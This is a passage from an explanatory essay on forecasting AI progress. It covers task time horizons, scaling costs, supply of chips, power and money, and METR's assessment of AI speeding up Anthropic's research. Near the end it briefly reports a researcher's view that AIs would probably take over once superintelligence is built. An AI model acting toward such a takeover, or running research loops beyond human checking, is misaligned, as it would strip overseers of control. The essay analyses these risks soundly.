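A rough check on Naam using these numbers places each band at its midpoint on a doubling scale, 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours, and draws a curve of METR's type through the two points for each month. On these curves, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months, only a little slower than METR's recent trend. The 80% horizon rises from about 13 minutes to 16 minutes, an increase of less than a third in seven months.

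This calculation is rough because it fits a curve to only two points, and the 80% lengths are far shorter than any task in either band. Still, it suggests that Naam is right about the 80% horizon but that his conclusion doesn't hold for the 50% horizon. OpenAI's agents have improved a lot on hard tasks but are still not reliable on easy ones.

One possible reason is that some failures are unrelated to the length of the task. Suppose one request in six is so unclear, or depends on such a faulty tool, that no agent could complete it. A perfect agent would then score 83%, and the 80% horizon would stay very short until the agent was nearly perfect. Naam adjusts for this problem and says his conclusions hold under different assumptions about its size. Still, such failures distort the 80% figure the most.

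The mix of tasks also changed over the year. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. Researchers may have learned which jobs the agents do well, which would exaggerate the improvement, or they may equally have given the agents harder jobs as they improved, which would hide some of it. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks.

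But METR's older tasks leave out much of what makes work difficult. Lee points out that tests use self-contained tasks with clear goals, while a job often depends on other people and its goal may change halfway through. Companies also train for the tests. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, and two of its other writers warned in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that developers sometimes improve benchmark scores in ways that do not carry over smoothly to real use.

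*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of ability, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. Going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may be a much smaller or larger step than going from one-week tasks to two-week tasks. A 33-fold gap in task length therefore doesn't mean that AI is 33 times less able than the forecasters think.

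An AI agent that fails half the time can still save days of work, because a researcher can start several at once and throw away the failures. In a small survey that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the company's latest internal model to having help from a mid-career human engineer equipped with a 2024 model. Their answers may be biased, since they work for the company that makes the model.

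The figures suggest that AI is less capable in real work than on tests but is improving at a fairly similar rate. They fit a general slowdown less well. The exception is reliability, which does seem to be improving slowly. This is a serious objection to any forecast in which AI soon runs research without people checking it, but a weaker one to forecasts in which people work with agents and can catch their mistakes.

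### Why checkable work comes first

Companies now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the steps that led to success more likely. This works best when the grader is fast, cheap to run and hard to fool. A computer can run a program's tests in seconds and check a formal proof line by line. But if the model proposes a research direction, it may take a year to find out whether the idea was good, and experts may still disagree.

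Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems in a format that companies had not trained for, though it had too little early data to be sure. A computer can score WeirdML answers, as it can in programming and mathematics, so gains may depend on what companies choose to train for, with easy checking only making a subject more convenient to choose.

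Agents can already do very long tasks when everything about the task can be checked. In the MirrorCode test, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes in *Import AI 466* (2026), an AI has to rebuild an existing program, so the correct output is known from the original. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit, in several programming languages for $100 to $400. But 8 of the 25 programs were not fully reproduced by any model.

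In one task in METR's November study, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Newsroom America says that METR's staff considered none of the test designs useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach a standard that METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both can be true if a design can pass METR's bar without being good enough for a researcher to use, though Newsroom America doesn't explain where the bar is. The current quality of the designs favours the sceptics, but their rate of improvement doesn't.

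Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a related warning from METR that its earlier study of research speed at Anthropic may overstate the real improvement because it relies on an index of easily checked tasks.

### Whether the gains will spread

People who think test scores reflect real work can point to the year's improvement in test design and to OpenAI's success rates for different kinds of work. OpenAI gives 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds 69% for communication and 58% for analysis. Agents do better at these two, which have no simple right answer, than at some kinds of programming, so their success doesn't depend only on how easy the work is to check.

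But the difference between the 25% for code and the 69% for communication may be partly because failures in code are harder to overlook. A colleague can miss an error in a plausible summary more easily than one that crashes a program. TechRadar also reports that agents' work can look finished and still need substantial correction.

Sceptics also have more direct evidence. Some of the weakest results are for work like METR's test-design task. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's agents had a 29% success rate at building environments for training and testing models. It also reports that OpenAI's staff still think they are better than AI at picking promising research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, though one of them doubted that the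 advantage in picking ideas would last long. Kapoor, who expects AI to spread slowly, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks.

Alexander's evidence that AI abilities rise together does not prove that test scores show what AI can do in real work. The evidence comes from tests that mostly have known answers, and judgement may not improve at the same rate as the abilities those tests measure.

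AI might not need much judgement if people or other AIs could divide large projects into small, checkable pieces. Cotra observes that hardly any task is a year long in the way that fixing a simple bug is an hour long. Most big software projects consist of many smaller tasks that different people do in parallel. If all projects were like this, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size, with some of them acting as managers. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project rely on a shared sense of its purpose that no list of tasks captures. Dividing six months of work cleanly enough that nobody needs that shared sense might take two months. Most of that time would go to deciding what is worth doing and what counts as done, which is much closer to designing a good test than to passing one.

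## Whether computing power, data, electricity and money can keep growing

AI companies have improved their models largely by using more chips, text, electricity and money. Some sceptics accept that this has worked but doubt that these inputs can keep multiplying every year.

### What each improvement costs

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that relates a model's error to the computing power that went into training it. Error here means how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, by Tremlett and Ord (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord reads an exponent of about −0.05 off the best-known graphs:

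error ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Here *C* is computing power. Doubling it cuts the error by 3.4%, and multiplying it by ten cuts the error by 11%. Halving the error takes 20 doublings, or about a million times the computing power. Halving it again takes another millionfold increase, at which point, as Ord told 80,000 Hours, "probably it's game over". If the computing power used in training runs grows fourfold a year, each halving takes ten years.

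A small fall in error can still bring a large change in ability. GPT-4 took roughly 10,000 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2, which on this formula reduces the error by only 37%. Yet GPT-4 could solve difficult problems, whereas GPT-2 produced rudimentary text. The formula predicts the computing power needed to reduce error much better than it predicts the resulting abilities.

### Ord's case that the cheap gains are nearly over

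Companies can use computing power for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, for reinforcement learning afterwards, or for inference, the running of the finished model. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord argues that pre-training has stalled as a source of gains and that reinforcement learning, which took over from it, yields little improvement for the computing power it uses.

His main evidence is a pair of charts for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Using 100 times as much computing power on each answer raised its score on AIME, a school mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much on reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 10,000 times as much computing power.

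This hardly mattered while companies did very little reinforcement learning. If it adds 1% to the cost of pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total bill by about 9%. Once it costs as much as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the bill by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025, and Ord thought in October that the other leading companies were probably close. He estimates that another improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning, which would need more electricity than anyone could supply.

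Companies can still get better answers by running models for longer. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 with the model he assumes it was built on, and attributed 63%, 82% and 92% of the improvement on three tests to longer answers. A company can spread the one-time cost of training over all its customers, but it has to pay for every longer answer.

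Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* uses a METR chart to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work they replace. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour, about the price of a human engineer, on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks at the limit of its ability, which it failed half the time. Ord warns that the OpenAI figures may be several times too high, because METR seems to have estimated the prices.

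In February 2026 he predicted that scaling would contribute about half as much to AI progress as it had since 2020, with "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He expected only a slight slowdown in 2026 and thought METR's time horizons might keep rising because METR doesn't limit its spending on each task, so their continued rise this year doesn't refute his prediction. He also allows that a new kind of scaling could take over, as has happened before.

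### Epoch AI's reply on running costs

Epoch AI agrees in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the hardest tasks are expensive when a model first manages them, but says the price soon falls. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the price generally falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, through better chips, shorter reasoning and small models trained to imitate large ones. It concedes that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the small models, which tend to be more brittle.

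Ord and Epoch AI can both be right. If costs fall at Epoch AI's rate, a task that costs ten times the human price when a model can first do it would match the human price 12 to 17 months later. High running costs would delay the wide use of each new ability by a year or so, but they would not stop a rich company or government from using it at once, as OpenAI did when it set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem. So high running costs are a better argument against rapid economic change than against danger.

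Epoch AI's argument about reinforcement learning is stronger. Ord estimated his slope from only a few points, on charts where OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes. Epoch AI also cites a much smaller-scale study in which one training method improved more than twice as fast as another as computing power increased. If a better method doubled Ord's slope, his 10,000-fold increase in computing power would shrink to 100-fold.

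### Chips and electricity against the 2024 forecast

In 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* forecast that the computing used in training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. The largest run would then use about 2 × 10^29 arithmetic operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training. Epoch AI expected electricity to be the first limit and chip manufacturing the second.

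The forecast for chips looks reasonable so far. Epoch AI thought a single company might have the equivalent of 100 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, for one training run (range 20 million to 400 million). The world had more than 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total grew at the same rate, it would pass 100 million early in 2028 and approach 600 million by January 2030, when one company would need about a sixth of the world's supply for such a run.

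Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Total AI computing power is growing only 2.5-fold a year, so the leading developers are taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30% of all AI computing power in 2025. If their use grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would be using all of it in about three years. From around 2028, their use could then grow no faster than the total supply.

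Shortages of computing power have already appeared. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that Anthropic's customers were running into usage limits and outages because it had too few servers. In May, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* concluded that a general shortage was probably near if demand kept outgrowing supply. Epoch AI expected frontier models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. Memory is a particular pressure, making up 63% of the cost of AI chip components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

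Electricity has so far been less of a constraint than Epoch AI feared in its 2024 study. It estimated that AI data centres in North America had a capacity of about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023, and that the United States would have room for about 30 gigawatts by 2030. The AI chips installed worldwide by January 2026 already needed more than 10 gigawatts, and by July Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put worldwide capacity at tens of gigawatts. These figures cover different areas, so the comparison is rough.

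Grid connections are harder to get than land. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's suppliers spread 1.43 gigawatts over five sites, partly to use power connections and permits that different developers already held. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that a large expansion of power supply would take three to five years from the decision to build. A company that wants much more power in 2030 therefore has to commit by 2027.

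### Text and its substitutes

Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens of usable text, images and video would be available in 2030. The low figure would support a training run less than a third as large as the one the study forecast, and the high figure would support a run a thousand times larger than that forecast.

*Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, is more pessimistic. It predicts that natural text will run out and growth in training compute will slow at about the same time, between 2027 and 2029. Training compute would then grow three to four times more slowly, so matching the scaling of the six years after ChatGPT would take another 20 to 25 years. Crucial abilities might be decades away if training models to reason only brings out abilities they already gained in pre-training.

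Companies can replace some of the missing text with synthetic data, which models write themselves, and with reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. Ord grants that reinforcement learning has taken AI systems past human level before, because it does not confine them to imitating people. But it gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computing power as predicting text does. It also works best on tasks whose results can be checked, so a shortage of text would probably do less harm in mathematics and programming than in work that depends on judgement.

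### Spending and revenue

Money may be the tightest limit before 2030. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 at $720–740 billion. Their spending in the third quarter was 84% higher than a year earlier. If their annual spending kept growing at that rate, it would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of current US GDP.

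The companies are already running short of cash. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025, but were $45.2 billion short a year later. Bank of America estimates a shortfall of about $163 billion in 2027, on capital spending of up to $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Investors have begun to object. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that Google's owner, Alphabet, lost nearly $500 billion of its market value in one day in October, even though sales at its cloud division had more than doubled in a year.

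Epoch AI argued in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit. Lenders had committed nearly $50 billion to data centres and chips for Anthropic, much of it before the company's revenue took off. But most of the loans relied on promises by Broadcom and Google to cover part of the losses if payments stopped. Investors who lent $4.5 billion for chips without such a promise charged 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%, partly because they would be repaid last. Broadcom and Google both profit from selling the chips, so a fall in demand for AI would hurt the borrower and its guarantors at the same time. The loans show that money was available in a boom, but they are much weaker evidence of what lenders would do after a bad year.

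Revenue has grown quickly too. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. By the third quarter it was spending on computing power at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. OpenAI has published graphs in which its revenue and computing power both triple each year, and argues that each drives the other. Ord doubts that more computing power raises revenue in proportion, because it reduces a model's error so slowly. He thinks revenue more likely determines how much computing power a company can afford. If he is right, a company with disappointing sales will have to slow its expansion, however much its models improve with more computing power.

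### Better algorithms, and slower growth or a halt

Better algorithms let companies get the same result from less computing power. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a LessWrong post, puts this gain at about threefold a year, with another 1.4-fold from better hardware. Epoch AI's figure of a five- to tenfold yearly fall in running costs implies a gain from algorithms of roughly 3.6- to sevenfold once that hardware improvement is taken out. Over three years, a threefold yearly gain compounds to 27-fold, while a sevenfold gain compounds to more than 300-fold.

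The estimates differ partly because one measures the computing power used to develop a model, and the other measures the price of getting a given score from a finished one. Prices also change with competition, and a small model can be trained to do well on a benchmark without matching a larger one on other tasks. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given score had fallen remarkably fast, but also that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models. The first finding supports Epoch AI's view for abilities that models already have, and the second supports Ord's view for new ones.

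These rates give a rough estimate of how much a spending limit would slow growth in effective computing power. If new computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, a tenfold gain takes about 14 months. If spending stopped growing, new computing power would rise only 1.4-fold a year as chips improved, and the same gain would take about 19 months. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If they improved only 1.7-fold a year, which is half the pace on a logarithmic scale, a tenfold gain would take about 31 months.

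The evidence therefore supports slower growth, perhaps from 2027 or 2028, much better than it supports a halt. Progress would stop only if spending collapsed and algorithms stopped improving. A crash could make spending collapse for a few years, but none of these limits on inputs is a reason to expect algorithms to stop improving.

Even if chip production stopped, the chips already made would keep working. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped by the end of 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. Limits on inputs could keep those agents below human ability for longer, but there would be enough of them for the scenario of millions of AIs that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe.

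## Whether AI that does AI research will speed up its own progress

AI systems now help researchers find better algorithms, so recursive self-improvement could speed up progress even without extra chips or money. Forecasts that put superintelligence a year or two away depend on this loop. Sceptics answer that research gets harder as a field advances, and that experiments need chips as well as ideas.

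### Good's argument and Thorstad's objections

In 1965, I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a still better one. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

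Even if each AI can design a better one, progress won't necessarily speed up, because the improvements could shrink. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the successor manages only a 5% improvement, and each later gain is half the one before. The machines then never get more than about 21% better than the first. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), Chalmers dealt with this problem by adding the premise that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under that premise, the gains don't shrink.

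The philosopher David Thorstad rejects that premise in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). His main objection is that good ideas get harder to find, because researchers pick the easy ones first. He draws on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb compared research effort with its results. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. By 2014, keeping that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research productivity had fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, or by half about every 13 years.

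Thorstad adds that a process with many parts can be held up by whichever part improves least, and that chips are approaching physical limits. He also points out that decades of exponential growth in computing power brought only roughly linear gains in the playing strength of chess programs.

These objections count most against the hypothesis in his title, that machines will improve at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The growth premise could be true even if progress fell far short of that.

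### When each improvement speeds up the next

Economists describe the contest between better researchers and harder problems with a short equation. Let *S* be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets from a fixed stock of chips, and let *R* be research effort. Leaving out a constant that sets the units:

growth rate of *S* = *R*^λ · *S*^(−β)

Here λ (lambda) measures how strongly extra effort speeds up progress, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

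Now suppose AI does all the research. Software that is twice as good lets the same chips do twice as much research, so *R* is proportional to *S*. Replacing *R* with *S* gives a growth rate of *S*^(λ − β), which increases over time only if λ is larger than β. Economists write this condition as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β is roughly the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort.

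If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, *r* is 1.2. Each doubling of *S* then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so the next doubling takes about 7% less time. If λ is 0.35 and β is still 0.5, *r* is 0.7, and each doubling takes about 11% longer than the last.

These differences start small but compound. If the first doubling takes four months, a thousandfold gain (ten doublings) takes 30 months when *r* is 1.2 and 67 months when it is 0.7. The next thousandfold gain takes 15 months in the first case and nearly 16 years in the second. An *r* below 1 therefore rules out an explosion but still allows a great deal of progress in the first few years.

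Bloom and colleagues' transistor figures are less discouraging on this measure than they look. Between the early 1970s and 2014, the number of researchers doubled about four times while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so *r* was about 5. A similar calculation for the US economy as a whole gives about 0.3. Falling research productivity is compatible with either result, because progress depends on how fast research effort can grow in response. The number of human chip designers can't double every two years, but a company can copy an AI as often as its computers allow.

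Published estimates of *r* for software fall on both sides of 1. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that *r* was about 1.4 for computer vision and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, adjusted the computer vision figure for differences between that field and today's AI and settled on 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

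None of these estimates is solid. They depend on rough counts of researchers, and computing power grew over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from computing power. Also, *r* need not stay constant. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a feedback loop that sustains itself until the research becomes too difficult.

The equation also assumes that AI has replaced every human researcher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the period before that, when some tasks still need a person. Better AI then helps by doing more work per chip and by taking over tasks that previously only people could do. The tasks depend on each other, so a company that makes its AI more efficient but not more capable ends up with plenty of finished code waiting for a few human decisions. If those decisions took a fifth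 of the original working time, the project could go at most five times faster, even if AI did everything else instantly.

### Experiments need chips

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. How much this limits the loop depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments. At zero, neither can replace the other at all. A standard formula for research output, with equal weight on computing power *C* and labour *L*, is:

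output = (½*C*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The table shows how much output rises if labour grows and computing power doesn't.

| Elasticity of substitution | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the output | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, a data centre full of geniuses could at most double the pace of research. If it is 0.8, the limit is sixteen times the current pace, though a tenfold increase in labour would fall far short of that. Small errors in estimating the elasticity therefore matter little today, but they will matter a great deal if AI increases research labour much further.

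In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily computing power and labour can replace each other. In their baseline model they do so easily, so AI researchers could speed up progress without more chips. Their other model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments and gives an elasticity of about zero. That would mean extra researchers achieve almost nothing unless computing power grows with them. Their data on wages and research computing power were poor, and they do not claim to have settled which model is right.

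Daniel Eth and Davidson had already answered the general objection for Forethought in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They argue that with better algorithms each experiment needs less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them, and that AI researchers could design smaller tests and waste less computing power. This answer works well for ideas that can be tested on a small model, but less well if ideas that help small models often fail in large ones. Researchers would then need to run the largest test possible, which would still take up most of the company's chips, however good the software had become.

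The objection applies to an explosion driven by software alone, so it weakens if the stock of chips keeps growing, as it has so far.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to try to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, including results for three recent models that Anthropic had not released.

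METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* appeared on 5 November 2026. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which steady exponential growth in the length of tasks AI can complete appears roughly as a straight line. Anthropic's progress on this index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

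METR judged from all its evidence that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, for example, it would be 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the speed-up began.

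AI contributes to AI research mostly by helping people. It could not yet make very significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". One Anthropic researcher, quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, said the company was finding promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which ones worked.

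METR also looked for shortages of computing power, data or algorithmic ideas that would stop further progress within a year, and found no evidence of significant ones. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of these shortages changed several times as it got more information.

### Disputes over the size of the speed-up

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different reasonable ways of analysing the scores, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier results may have understated what its models could do, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its rivals may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

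80,000 Hours describes another challenge from Ord, based on the fact that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors. Such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. This is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, because a company whose computing power grows steadily on average can still use it in uneven steps.

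Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the test scores are not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic did not redact. METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks, which anyone would need in order to estimate *r* or σ.

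Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report of Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

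Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR takes no payment from Anthropic but uses its models for free. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. But thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. That makes it less likely that they found one because they expected to.

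Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. In August the company said publicly that the pace had risen by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

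Anthropic changed its position within days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November for Anthropic's planned share sale, in which the company says it has now met the threshold. Anthropic bases this on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A document dated the day before says that Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest released model, had probably not met it. The claim in the filing is therefore partly a forecast by a company about to sell shares, and it adds less to METR's evidence than it first appears to.

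All these figures concern tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may not have doubled. The index could also miss real gains. 80,000 Hours notes that METR has observed that AI's math scores have not started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

### Why a doubled rate does not show a self-sustaining loop

A feedback loop can amplify progress without sustaining itself. Suppose a 10% better model raises research output by 5%, and 5% more research output improves the next model by 4%. That 4% leads to another 1.6%, and so on. Because each gain is smaller than the last, the total levels off at nearly 17%, two-thirds more than the original 10%.

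In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, who works at METR, Althoff and colleagues (2026) build their models from chains of this kind and multiply the strengths of the links around each loop to find out whether progress accelerates. Their rough calculation, published in September, suggests the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but are getting stronger. They also warn that AI could improve at the benchmarks used in AI research without improving at more valuable work.

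METR's result does not refute theirs, because one measurement of the pace can't show whether *r* is above 1. If AI has made Anthropic's researchers ten times as productive, *R* rises tenfold, which multiplies the growth rate in the equation for *S* by 10^λ. With a λ of 0.35, that is 2.2, close to what METR found. But a λ of 0.35 with a β of 0.5 gives an *r* of 0.7, the case in which the loop fades. The same doubling could also come from a smaller productivity gain and a higher λ, with *r* above 1.

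Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI doing AI research. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as earlier models. That acceleration followed from a new way of training models.

Cotra, who took no part in the assessment, draws a more alarming conclusion. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that researchers' work must have sped up far more than overall progress, because better software is only one source of progress, alongside larger training runs. If software used to account for half of overall progress and computing power still grows at the same rate as before, software progress has to triple for overall progress to double, or become 2.5 times as fast if software accounted for two-thirds.

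Experiments further reduce the effect of extra labour. Cotra assumes an elasticity of 1 and equal weights, so labour has to increase by the square of the increase in software progress. Allowing for uncertainty, she puts the required increase in labour at four to nine times. She raises this to perhaps ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas faster, so AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the new pace.

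Anthropic's staff report something similar. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that users of the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive, double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figure comes partly from informal Slack polls, and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a METR trial with the AI tools of early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

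Cotra's calculation is also sensitive to σ. With an elasticity of 0.8, making software progress 2.5 to 3 times as fast takes about 8 to 14 times the labour. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, no amount of labour could produce that speedup. So if METR is right about the doubling and its cause, the tightest version of the compute limit is probably wrong, unless Anthropic also gave its researchers many more chips for experiments.

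The doubling is evidence against the view that AI would have little effect on research this year. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times. According to 80,000 Hours, he now says he was seriously wrong. On Ord's reading, he may have been nearly right, because if progress is 1.4 times as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI has added about a third to the old rate.

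Naam asked a fair question in his September post, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, but the post now looks too dismissive. He read OpenAI's figures for real research tasks as flat. The company's November figures show clear gains on long tasks but little improvement in reliability. This fits METR's finding at Anthropic that AI helps researchers a great deal while they still check its work. A full loop in which AI speeds up its own progress would need AI to do much more of that checking itself.

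Several forecasters have nonetheless shortened their timelines sharply. Cotra says a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration keeps compounding, leads to superintelligence within a year. The report moved Greenblatt's estimate a lot towards one to two years. Shlegeris gives about a one in three chance that AI companies build superintelligence within the next year, and thinks AIs would then probably take over. Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had come to expect a later date than the one in *AI 2027*, but Mother Jones quotes him as saying that the intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all".

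These forecasts need the rate of progress to keep rising, but METR's published data show only one change of slope, followed by a year of faster growth. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further, so continuing acceleration is possible, but an *r* below 1 would fit the public evidence about as well. A measurement at one company could also miss a loop that spans the industry. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that companies that copy each other's improvements can form a self-amplifying loop together even if none of them has one alone.

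Todd reaches a similar date by a different route. Early in 2026, Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research from start to finish, and by August it did about a quarter, under human supervision. Todd extends that trend and finds that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year, as thezvi reports. This assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to hand over than the first quarter. They probably are harder, since people likely delegated the easy work first, and the company would need human researchers until AI could do the last of those tasks.

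## Whether very capable AI would change the world quickly

Even if AI comes to do nearly all of its own research, the results won't change how most people live until they are used outside the laboratory. Electricity took about forty years to show up in productivity figures. Some growth sceptics expect AI to take decades too, however good the models get.

### Four stages, each with its own speed

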